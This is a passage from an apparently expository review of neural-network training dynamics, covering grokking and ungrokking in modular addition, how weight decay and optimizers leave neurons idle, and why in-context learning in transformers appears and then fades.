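The point of reversal depends on the network's training history, an effect physicists call hysteresis. Networks that had already grokked still reached about 70% accuracy when the subset had 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. Maintaining an established rotation circuit apparently takes at most about half the data needed to build one.

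The factor of two is rough, because the figure of 2,000 comes from a single run and results vary greatly between random starts. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and another of their runs, with only 1,532 pairs, reached 100% after about 10 million steps at 55%. Some of the difference between old and new networks may therefore come from new networks that had not finished learning.

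The training loss provides better evidence. At every subset size, networks that started with the rotation circuit ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The latter had evidently converged to a worse solution or not yet reached the better one. This explanation fits the theorem for κ below 2, where there is only one best way to divide strength between two given circuits, so a network's history can matter only by determining which circuits it has formed.

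For κ above 2, training history could affect the outcome even with the same two circuits. An established circuit can then add strength with a smaller increase in the penalty than a new one, so training can get stuck with whichever circuit is already large. The intermediate accuracies after ungrokking suggest κ below 2, though they could also come from several versions of the rotation circuit with different efficiencies. In either case, the network's past affects which circuit it ends up with, and a theory based only on the current data and penalty would leave this out.

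### Memorized wrong answers

In the experiments so far, memorization and rotation give the same answers to the training questions, so it is hard to tell how much of each remains. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, separated them by putting wrong answers into the training set. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half the pairs in a modular addition task and replaced the answers to 35% of those pairs with random ones. A rule cannot produce these random answers, so any network that gives them must have memorized them.

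Without weight decay, the networks gave the wrong answers they had memorized but also answered unseen questions correctly. Doshi and colleagues could tell the neurons apart by their weights, which rise and fall periodically in neurons that take part in rotation but not in memorizing neurons. Deleting the least periodic neurons removed the memorized wrong answers and left the rule intact, while deleting the most periodic ones did the opposite.

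With enough weight decay, the networks first learned the whole training set, including its false answers, and then unlearned the false ones. Training accuracy dropped suddenly from 100% to about 65%, because the networks now gave the true answer where the training set had a false one. Almost all the memorizing neurons were gone, and periodic neurons had replaced them. Doshi and colleagues describe this as weight decay converting memorizing neurons into periodic ones. If so, the old circuit was overwritten, since the same neurons now have a different pattern of weights.

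Networks with batch normalization, a method that rescales each neuron's signal using the current batch of examples, gave similar answers for a different reason. Their memorizing neurons remained, but the networks weakened those neurons' signals and strengthened those of the periodic neurons. Memorization was dormant, and strengthening the memorizing neurons' signals again might have been enough to restore it. Judging by their answers alone, the two sets of networks could look equally free of memorized errors.

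Weight decay removed the network's memorization of the wrong answers even though those answers were still in the training set and memorizing them still lowered the training loss. This happened because memorizing them increased the weight penalty by more than it reduced the loss, which is the same threshold as in the two-weight circuit, now in a larger network. Very strong decay also destroyed the rule after the network had learned it.

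### How quickly decay works

Boursier and colleagues proved that, for small λ, training fits the data quickly and then the weights drift slowly. Their theory predicts that the delay before generalization grows in proportion to 1/λ. They illustrate it with a 20 × 20 table generated from three underlying patterns, with half the entries hidden. Their network soon fitted the visible entries using many patterns. Much later, all but three of these decayed toward zero, and the network filled in the hidden entries correctly. Their proof doesn't cover modular addition with the usual loss, because there the weights would grow without limit in the absence of weight decay.

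Experiments on modular addition nevertheless come close to the prediction. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several weight decay strengths, with a modulus of 97 and a learning rate of 0.001. The last column of the table gives the delay in multiples of 1/(ηλ), the time decay alone takes to shrink a weight to 37% of its original size.

| Decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average step | Multiples of 1/(ηλ) |
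|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | 87 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Increasing weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, made grokking happen in about a sixth as many steps. If the same trend held at 0.01, grokking would occur at roughly step 77,000, so those runs may have been too short to show it. At 2 and above, the penalty on the circuits' weights probably outweighed how much they could reduce the loss.

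*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a weaker dependence in a wider set of 356 runs, with the delay proportional to about λ^(−0.64). By the time a typical network generalized, its weight norm had fallen to 42% of its value at memorization. Decay clearly determines much of the timing, but the rotation circuit also needs time to form.

Two further results support the view that the slow drift causes the change. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyzes directions in which the weights can move without changing any training answer, so only decay acts along them. The delay it measured in modular addition scaled as this analysis predicted. Lin (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly raised or lowered the decay at different times before generalization. Early changes had no consistent effect. Later, but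 still well before test accuracy moved, raising the decay made generalization happen sooner and lowering it delayed generalization.

### Removing decay after grokking

If weight decay removed memorization, turning decay off might bring memorization back. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested this on a different task, using a small transformer that reads a string of brackets and reports how deeply nested each position is. The network trained on only 50 strings, and it grokked with a decay of 1 but never without decay. Xu then continued training the grokked network at four strengths of decay.

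| Decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Linear readout (R²) | Norm of the weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

Without weight decay, the weights grew to more than twice their former size, but accuracy hardly changed. Memorization was no longer penalized, yet it did not return, because the training loss was already low and memorizing the 50 strings would have reduced it only slightly. A penalty may therefore be needed to remove a circuit but not to keep it from coming back. Similarly, Mexican cavefish would presumably stay blind for a long time even if food suddenly became plentiful.

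The way the network stored the depth did change. The third column shows how well a weighted sum of the network's internal signals predicts the depth, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Decay made this simple readout worse, and removing decay restored it. A small neural network trained to read the same signals predicted the depth almost perfectly in every case, with an R² of 0.99, so decay had changed the encoding without losing the information. Anyone using only the simple readout would have wrongly concluded that the network had partly forgotten the depth and then remembered it.

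Xu also found that without weight decay, the network's attention, which determines how it combines earlier positions, became slightly more uneven. The memorizing network's attention was much more uneven, so this could be a small step back toward memorization. The change had little effect at 97% accuracy.

Without weight decay, the learned rule may not remain stable indefinitely. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network of a simpler type that grokked without any weight decay and later lost its ability to generalize. An otherwise identical network trained with a weight decay of 0.01 stayed close to its best accuracy for a long time. Xu's result therefore shows that the learned rule can persist after the penalty is removed, but it doesn't establish how long the rule will last.

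### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to this account is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a very small network learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without decay, compared with 90% at a decay of 0.1 and none at 1. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in their networks only when they used decay or another method that discourages overfitting (regularization).

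Singh and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their experiments refute the link between decay and cleanup. They trained networks to imitate the output of a network that had already grokked. These student networks generalized without decay, and their weights grew throughout training. But the teacher's output already contained information about the rule, and without a teacher, networks trained without decay did not grok within 15,000 steps. The experiment therefore shows only that decay is unnecessary when the network gets information about the rule from another source.

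Another rival explanation is numerical. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, without learning anything new. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that this growth eventually causes rounding errors that stop learning, and that the main role of decay is to prevent it. If so, decay would help the rotation circuit by letting learning continue, and its effect on memorization would be secondary. This explains why decay helps, but not why final accuracy after ungrokking depends on the size of the subset, which the efficiency explanation predicted.

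*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that L1 penalties also produce grokking on modular addition, as do penalties that favor weight matrices with few independent directions. Under L1, the sum of squared weights rose while the network generalized. Grokking therefore does not require the fall in that sum that Nanda and colleagues saw during cleanup.

Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent tends toward efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay adds to this tendency. If so, removing weight decay would slow grokking but not always prevent it, which is roughly what happens.

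A small model shows how memorization can shrink with no penalty at all. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, gave a network one weak signal that always predicts the right answer and hundreds of random inputs that don't. The random inputs can still fit most of the training set by coincidence. Let θ be the strength of the true signal in the output, from 0 to 1. The weights on the random inputs soon settle near

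w = (1 − θ) · b

where b is the set of weights that fits the training answers best using random inputs alone. As the network slowly learns the true signal and θ approaches 1, the memorizing weights shrink toward zero. The training loss does this itself, because memorized corrections become errors once the signal gives the right answer.

This works only if there are fewer random inputs than training examples. Otherwise the network can fit every answer perfectly using the random inputs, leaving no error to drive learning of the signal. With decay, the signal's final strength is 1 − λ/s, where s is its reward after accounting for what the random inputs can fit. This is the same formula as for the two-weight circuit, and it shows how too much decay can prevent generalization.

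The memorizing weights in this model all shrink by the same factor, so their pattern remains until they are extremely small. In the networks Doshi and colleagues studied, neurons took on a new pattern instead. So whether cleanup shrinks or overwrites a circuit may depend on whether the winning circuit needs the same neurons.

### The missing relearning test

No published experiment appears to measure how fast memorization returns after cleanup. Ungrokking experiments come close, since memorization takes over again, but their networks had first trained on every pair. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, training and test loss fall together, without a separate period of memorization. A network trained on all 12,769 pairs may therefore never have memorized much until ungrokking. Xu's experiment doesn't measure the return of memorization either, because it gave the network no new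 reason to memorize.

The wrong answers used by Doshi and colleagues would be a good way to test whether weight decay fully erases what a network has memorized. Two networks would each memorize a different set of wrong answers and lose them through weight decay. Both would then train, without decay, on the first network's set. If the first network learned it faster, some trace of the old answers must have survived. General differences in skill could not explain the result, since both networks would know the rule and would have memorized and unlearned the same number of errors.

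There is some reason to expect no savings after a long enough wait, because computers commonly store weights to about seven significant digits. If memorization and rotation share a weight, and only decay acts on the memorized part, that part would shrink until rounding erased it, after about 17,000 steps at the settings Nanda and colleagues used. Their training continued for 26,000 steps after cleanup, which would have been long enough. A network tested just after cleanup, when about 1% of the memorized part might remain, could give a different result.

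## Neurons left idle by penalties and optimizers

A network that has grokked modular addition may use only some of its neurons for the rule it has learned. That number depends heavily on the optimizer and on how the weight penalty enters its updates. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues compared networks that all added by rotation and found that in some of them, a third of a layer's neurons had become nearly idle.

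### Credit

The networks had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. The standard training procedure used Adam with coupled decay and set both the learning rate and λ to 0.001.

Sager and colleagues judged whether a neuron was in use by its outgoing weights, because a neuron with tiny outgoing weights hardly affects the next layer. If a is the norm of a neuron's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons in a layer is

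(Σa)² / Σa²

The number of effective neurons is 256 if all the neurons have the same a, and 128 if half have equal values and the rest have zero. After standard training, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, meaning their a was less than a tenth of the layer's average.

The explanation relies on what Sager and colleagues call credit, the size of the gradient on a neuron's incoming weights. Each update also has a part that doesn't come from the gradient, here the decay term λw. A neuron stays in use when its credit is large relative to that part. Suppose its incoming weights have a norm of 1, so the decay term has a size of 0.001. If the credit is 0.01, the training data mostly determine the direction of the update. If the credit is 0.0001, the update points mostly toward zero, and Adam still scales it up to a full-sized step.

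Differences in credit tend to persist because the gradient reaches a neuron's incoming weights through its outgoing weights. A neuron with small outgoing weights therefore receives little credit and shrinks further. When Sager and colleagues randomly shuffled the amounts of credit among the neurons at every step, nearly the whole layer stayed in use. In other runs, they randomly set at the start how much credit each neuron would receive, and the final concentration closely followed that assignment. So a neuron can go idle even if its computation was no less useful than its neighbors'.

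### Changing only the decay

To test the condition, Sager and colleagues rescaled every neuron's gradient to the layer's average size before passing it to Adam, without changing its direction. With this credit equalization, the layer had about 254 effective neurons and none were nearly unused. The network still added by rotation, though its test accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

Equalization changes a neuron's credit relative both to other neurons and to its own decay. The researchers separated these two effects by rescaling the gradient, the decay term or both.

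| Gradient | Decay term | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Equalized | Unchanged | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratio | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Equalized | Rescaled to keep the old ratio | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

Changing only the decay had the same effect as equalizing the gradients, but equalizing the gradients had no such effect when the decay changed along with them. This is strong evidence that, under Adam with coupled decay, the ratio of decay to gradient determines which neurons go idle.

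The neurons went idle during the grokking delay. At about step 100, when the networks had just fitted their training pairs, at least 255 of the 256 neurons were effective. By the time the networks generalized, between steps 1,250 and 1,500, only 151 to 172 were still effective, and that number changed little afterward. Most of the neurons that ended up idle had therefore probably helped memorize the training pairs. The speed of the decline is consistent with coupled decay under Adam. With decoupled decay and the same settings, an idle weight would take 693,000 steps to halve.

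Idle neurons can also become active again. Sager and colleagues switched networks that had already grokked to credit equalization, and the effective number of neurons rose above 243 within 300 steps. This is evidence that neurons can recover quickly, but not that they regain whatever they computed before. The decline after the opposite switch was much slower. After 30,000 steps of standard training, a network that had started with equalized credit still had about 185 effective neurons, and the number was still falling.

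### The kind of decay matters

Sager and colleagues also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on short, simple stories. The table shows the share of nearly unused units in the layers between its attention layers and the model's loss on text outside the training set.

| Training | Nearly unused | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| The same, with each unit's decay balanced against its gradient | 1.3% | 1.367 |
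| The same, with gradients equalized but the ratio to decay kept | 30.7% | 1.388 |
| AdamW with a decay of 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.330 |

Under Adam with an L2 penalty, about 2,200 of the 9,216 units were nearly unused, mostly in the first two of the model's six blocks. Balancing the decay prevented nearly all of this and slightly improved the model, which means many of these units could have been useful. AdamW gave the best loss and left the fewest units idle.

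Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks units that receive little gradient from the loss, including some that would have helped, but it is misleading to say that weight decay in general removes idle parts. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, and results from Adam with an L2 penalty may not carry over to it.

The 0.9% figure may, however, undercount the units that AdamW leaves idle. Suppose the AdamW runs used the same learning rates as the others, peaking at 0.002 and falling toward zero over 24,000 steps. A unit that received no gradient from the start would keep about 9% of its original size, close to the cutoff for counting as nearly unused. One that stopped receiving a gradient halfway through would keep about 65%, so the count would miss it.

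AdamW networks trained on modular addition for 80,000 steps with a decay of 1 still had more than 230 effective neurons, although an idle weight would have halved more than 100 times in that period. Under AdamW, even a very small gradient can offset the decay if its direction is consistent. Many of the neurons that AdamW kept at normal size were unnecessary for the task. When Sager and colleagues deleted the least important neurons one by one, AdamW networks needed an average of only 77 to stay above 95% accuracy, about as many as the 70 needed by networks trained with Adam and coupled decay.

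Earlier work on image recognition found a similar difference between the two kinds of decay. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Adam with an L2 penalty left about 70% of features removable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 40% with decoupled decay. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 47% and 3%. No features became removable without a penalty. Yaguchi and colleagues had traced the effect to neurons that few inputs activate. They calculated that the number of steps such a neuron's weights take to shrink to size δ grows only as log log(1/δ) under Adam with an L2 penalty, but as log(1/δ) under gradient descent with momentum.

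Decoupled decay does not always keep every neuron in use, as the 40% on CIFAR-10 shows. One possible reason is that many networks multiply each neuron's signal by a trainable number, called a gain, which decay can also shrink. When Sager and colleagues added gains to their first hidden layer and used coupled decay, 231 of its 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. Another exception involves the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. In a transformer with 4,096 neurons in its middle layer, gradients eventually became so small that this constant limited the steps, and AdamW also left many neurons idle. The credit condition explained only about half of that effect.

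Neurons can also go idle because their updates are too small. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimizer that computes one update for a whole matrix of weights and has become popular for large language models. Some neurons' shares of that update can stay very small, so they learn little and continue to receive weak gradients. The team found these dead neurons in its own models and in published ones, mostly in early layers. Its replacement optimizer gives neurons updates of equal size and prevented the problem. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained this way scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, than one trained with Muon. The new optimizer also changed other things, so keeping neurons alive may not account for all of the gain.

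### Neurons that shrink and neurons that turn

A neuron that survives weight decay may still lose its old function. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tracked 200 neurons learning a curve from four points under plain gradient descent. Each neuron has a strength, the product of its incoming and outgoing weight sizes, and a direction, the ratio between its incoming weights. The direction determines which inputs activate the neuron.

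With weight decay, the network fitted the points within about 450 steps. The neurons' strengths then fell until about step 16,000. Over the remaining 64,000 steps, the active neurons turned until nearly all pointed in one of a few directions, a process the researchers call condensation. Neurons with the same direction compute the same thing up to scale, so the network behaved like a much smaller one. Without decay, the network also fitted the points quickly, but its neurons never condensed.

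Weight decay turns neurons only indirectly, by preventing the network from fitting the data exactly. The small remaining error produces a gradient that turns each active neuron toward the nearby direction that would reduce the error most.

A neuron that no training example activates gets no gradient from the training loss. Xu and colleagues proved that such a neuron keeps its direction while its strength decays exponentially, as in the noiseless model of an unrewarded circuit. With their settings, the strength falls to about one ten-millionth of its starting value after 80,000 steps.

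The outcome for the multiplication circuit therefore depends on whether addition examples still activate its neurons. If they don't, decay under plain gradient descent only shrinks the circuit, but if they do, it can help overwrite the circuit, even when addition doesn't need those neurons. Neurons in a large network often respond to many kinds of input, so overwriting may be common. The theory covers only small networks with a single input and no noise. Xu and colleagues found that stronger decay aligned the attention weights of a small transformer trained with AdamW, but their proofs don't cover that transformer.

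### Recruiting idle neurons for a new task

Idle neurons can help a network learn something new. Sager and colleagues took networks trained on addition and then trained them on subtraction, which uses the same angles but combines them differently. Networks with idle neurons reached 90% accuracy after an average of 640 steps, compared with 1,540 for networks with equalized credit and 1,410 for new networks.

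In a separate set of runs, the researchers deleted the idle neurons before retraining. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach 90% accuracy on five new tasks.

| New task | With idle neurons | Idle neurons deleted | Credit equalized | New network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| b − a | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
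| a + b with the answers relabeled | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

Deleting the idle neurons removed about two-thirds of the advantage over equalized networks on a − b and about half on b − a. Idle neurons gave no advantage when the network could keep its addition features and change only how it read out the answer. On multiplication, every network that had first learned addition learned more slowly than a new one. So idle neurons helped most when the task needed new combinations of features the network already had.

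The weights of an idle neuron matter here even if they hold no useful pattern, because the idle neurons in the intact networks had small but nonzero weights that training could still enlarge. The researchers deleted neurons by setting all their weights to zero, which left those neurons with no gradient and kept them out of later training.

Using spare capacity is different from recovering an old ability, though the two can look alike in a relearning test. The networks with idle neurons show savings of 0.5 (1 − 652/1,300) compared with a new network on subtraction, which they had never learned. Mexican cavefish similarly reuse their empty eye sockets for vibration sensors, but this doesn't restore their sight.

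A relearning test therefore needs a comparison network with about as many idle neurons as the network under test. Researchers could also replace the idle neurons' weights with random values of the same size before retraining. If the old ability returned just as quickly, the idle neurons would have provided room for learning, not a surviving pattern. Sager and colleagues tested only new tasks, but their networks would suit this experiment because the idle neurons had probably helped to memorize the training pairs.

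Idle neurons are not always an advantage. Sager and colleagues note that, in research on networks that learn a long series of tasks, inactive neurons are a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn, and resetting them restores that ability. Whether idle neurons help may depend on whether training can still update them. Idle neurons also don't explain every case in which decay makes later learning easier. The language models that Han and colleagues pretrained with strong decay adapted better, but they were trained with AdamW, which left few units idle in the smaller language model. Some of their models predicted text worse after pretraining with strong decay but still performed better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest other reasons, including less overfitting and internal features that are easier to separate.

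### Networks evolved with a price on connections

Researchers can make connections a burden in simulated evolution, much as tissue is a burden to an animal. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks for 25,000 generations to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Some runs selected only for performance, while others also penalized the total length of connections. Networks evolved with the penalty had fewer connections and more clearly separated modules (0.42 against 0.18 on a standard measure), and they also performed better. When the task changed to a new combination of the same subproblems, they typically adapted in 3 generations instead of 65, or in 12 instead of 222.5 when the tasks came in the opposite order. Clune and colleagues attribute this faster adaptation to modules that evolution could recombine, not to idle parts.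 Without the penalty, networks did not become sparser even when mutations that removed connections were ten times as common as those that added them. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved simulated foragers whose energy use was proportional to the size of their networks. These networks ended up smaller than those that used no extra energy for size, but the foragers gathered about as much food. More seasonal changes in which foods were edible also led to smaller networks, but only when size used energy, apparently because the foragers found less food. This links the effect of a network's energy use to food scarcity, although Heesom-Green and colleagues caution that their environments were highly simplified.

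## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In the networks described so far, weight penalties removed memorized answers or left neurons idle. They can also keep a transformer from losing in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model can read a few product reviews labeled "good" or "bad" in its prompt and then label the next one.

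Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can disappear after a network acquires it, even while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers had mostly assumed that it would last.

### Copying a label or remembering it

The task used 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence had eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

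Two tests distinguished these strategies. The new-label test randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so memorized labels were useless and guessing scored 50%. In the no-match test, none of the examples showed the character to be labeled, so only a memorized label could help.

The main network had 12 layers and trained for up to 50 million steps, with no penalty on its weights. Accuracy on the new-label test rose, peaked and then slowly declined until in-context learning had disappeared. Accuracy on the no-match test rose slowly during the decline. An earlier study with the same settings stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so its results could not have shown the decline.

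Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Using 12,800 characters made it more gradual, probably because each character then appeared less often and was harder to memorize. The team also replaced the images with the LLaMA language models' numerical representations of word fragments. In-context learning again faded whenever it appeared, and it faded sooner than with images.

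Something similar happens with ordinary text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether language models similar to BERT could infer from a sentence whether a word was a noun or an adjective. Their accuracy on entirely new words fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while a weaker form of in-context learning declined much more slowly.

### A penalty that protects the circuit

Singh, Chan and colleagues then added an L2 penalty to the 12-layer network. As they strengthened the penalty, in-context learning declined more slowly, and eventually it did not decline within the length of training they tested. Above a strength of 0.0001, the fading returned, and the network also failed to learn to recall labels from its weights. With the penalty, the training loss leveled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall.

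They concluded that copying a label from the context takes smaller weights than memorizing every label. If so, weight decay preserved in-context learning because the copying circuit was more efficient, which is also why it favored the rotation circuit in modular addition.

In-context learning still faded when weight decay applied only to the attention layers, which find the matching example. It lasted much better when the decay applied to the layers that encode the images or to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each position separately and probably store many memorized facts. Weight decay seems to have preserved in-context learning by limiting memorization.

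This does not quite prove that the memorized solution has larger weights. The team used Adam with coupled decay, which strongly shrinks weights that receive little gradient. Each character was the one to be labeled in only about 2% of training steps, so the weights specific to it may have received little gradient for most of the run. Repeating the experiment with AdamW would help separate the two explanations.

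A penalty in the wrong place can itself cause the fading. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a smaller network in which an attention layer copies labels and an MLP memorizes them. In their simplified model, the two parts add their scores for the correct label. Let w be the strength of the copying part. Once the network has learned to copy, the loss with an L2 penalty on w is approximately

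c · e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

Here c measures how much of the task the MLP has yet to memorize. Setting the slope to zero gives

w · e^w = c/λ

The table shows how the best w falls as memorization proceeds.

| c/λ | Best strength of copying, w |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |

Without the penalty, w keeps growing, though ever more slowly, and in-context learning never fades in this model, but the 12-layer network lost the ability even without a penalty. One possible reason is that copying and memorizing are entirely separate in the simplified model but may compete for the same parts of a full transformer. Singh, Chan and colleagues found some evidence of such competition. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, and extra width did not consistently help networks trained on copying alone.

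### Disuse or replacement

The in-context circuit was still useful when it began to fade. Every training sequence contained matching examples, so copying still gave the right answer, just as rotation did during ungrokking. The reward for copying shrank only because another part of the network was learning to do the same job, as c does in the formula.

A network that can already copy labels from its context can still lower its loss by memorizing them, because attention usually puts a little weight on examples that don't match, which leaves the copied answer less than certain. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument precise for a simplified model in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. The error from copying has a minimum set by the number of irrelevant examples, while the avoidable error from memorizing shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is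 the number of times an item has appeared. With enough training, memorizing becomes more accurate than copying.

The fading is therefore best described as replacement, although by the end training may have barely rewarded the old circuit. Disabling that circuit at several points during the decline and measuring how much the training loss rises would test this directly. A later study disabled the attention heads responsible for copying when in-context learning was near its peak, and accuracy on new labels fell to chance. The study did not report the effect on training loss.

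### What the new strategy reuses

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a transformer small enough to examine in detail. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labeled images and a third to label, drawn from 12,800 characters.

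The strategy that took over combined memory with context. The network had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it could use this only to choose among the labels in the sequence. It picked the correct label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the correct label was present but next to the wrong image, and produced the correct label only 0.08% of the time when it was missing from the sequence.

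Both strategies rely on attention heads, which let one position in a sequence collect information from others. During in-context learning, layer 1 heads pass information about each image to the label that follows it. Layer 2 heads then find a label whose image resembles the new one and copy that label to the output. This arrangement is called an induction circuit. After the switch, the layer 1 heads attend mainly to the label itself. The layer 2 heads still copy a matching label, but they now match the new image to a label that the network has learned to associate with that character.

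The researchers showed this by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same training run. They joined the final layer 2 and output weights to layer 1 from earlier checkpoints. After the initial phase of learning, the combined networks behaved much like the originals, including during the period of in-context learning. When the researchers froze layer 1 at one checkpoint and took the rest from later ones, the behavior stopped changing. So layer 2 stayed almost the same when the network changed strategy, while layer 1 took on a new role. This resembles pleiotropy, since a part with a second use persists after its original use ends.

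They also built a small mathematical model of the change:

loss = (E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α · |a|² · |d|²

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ the error of its replacement. The vectors a and d each represent parts that only one strategy uses, and the vectors that enter both errors represent the shared parts. If μ is above zero, even perfect in-context learning leaves some loss, so training keeps improving the replacement. Once E₂ reaches zero, E₁ no longer affects the loss. The last term, which represents competition for layer 1, then shrinks a exactly as an L2 penalty would, with a strength that depends on the size of d. The in-context circuit disappears even though the model has no general penalty on weights. In the model, a only shrinks, but in the transformer the layer 1 heads acquired a different attention pattern, which is closer to overwriting.

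With μ = 0, the strategy that develops faster wins and stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if copying were as accurate as the competing strategy. In the original task, the matching example was usually a different drawing of the same character, so the match was imperfect. When the researchers used the identical image, in-context learning persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network like the one from 2023, though ordinary fading in that network was so slow that it was still incomplete when the comparison run ended.

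### Fading in mixtures of Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) also studied the fading in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. Each training mixture had between 4 and 2,048 chains, with ten symbols per chain. A network can predict the next symbol by counting how often each symbol follows another in the sequence, which also works for new chains, or by recognizing which training chain produced the sequence and using that chain's memorized probabilities.

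With 128 chains, the networks abruptly learned to count after about 600 steps. Their predictions then slowly worsened for new chains but kept improving for the training chains. After the networks had gone back to using memorized chains, the researchers could reconstruct the chains' probabilities from MLP neurons, which they could not do during the counting phase. Here too, the old method, counting, still worked when a more accurate one replaced it. Memorization was more accurate because recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer symbols than estimating all its probabilities from scratch.

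*Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper on the same kind of task, adds that the memorized solution may arrive later because it needs a more complex circuit. It eventually takes over because it predicts the training data better. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this trade-off between complexity and accuracy into a formula that closely predicted the networks' outputs throughout training without using their weights. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, supported a similar account by measuring the complexity of their networks.

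This account may also explain why an L2 penalty helps. The preference for simple solutions in Wurgaft's formula matters less as training data accumulate, because even a small advantage in accuracy adds up over many examples. An L2 penalty with a fixed λ is added to the average loss, so its influence does not fade. If the memorized solution requires larger weights, the penalty can keep training from ever favoring it.

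More varied data can have the same effect. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower threshold, networks memorize the chains without learning to count transitions. Between the two, they learn to count and later lose the ability. The time until they lose it grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes the ability last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, they apparently keep it indefinitely, because they can no longer store the chains reliably.

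Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits, and the part that survived was the opposite of the one that survived in the handwriting task. Layer 1 kept attending to the previous symbol, which both methods require. Layer 2 switched from matching earlier occurrences of the current symbol to gathering information from the whole sequence. Which part of a fading circuit survives therefore seems to depend on what the method that replaces it can use.

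Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the fading requires competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which fits data with fixed features and cannot form new circuits. On a task of inferring straight-line rules from examples, kernel regression first learned a general solution and, according to their theory, would memorize the training rules given far more data. The general solution was approximately the memorized one without its finer details, so on this view it remains as the coarse part of the memorized solution. Their experiments suggest that transformers memorize through similar details, since removing these from the training rules substantially delayed memorization. But the attention patterns in the Markov chain networks also changed, so added detail cannot be the whole explanation there.

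### Could the ability be relearned?

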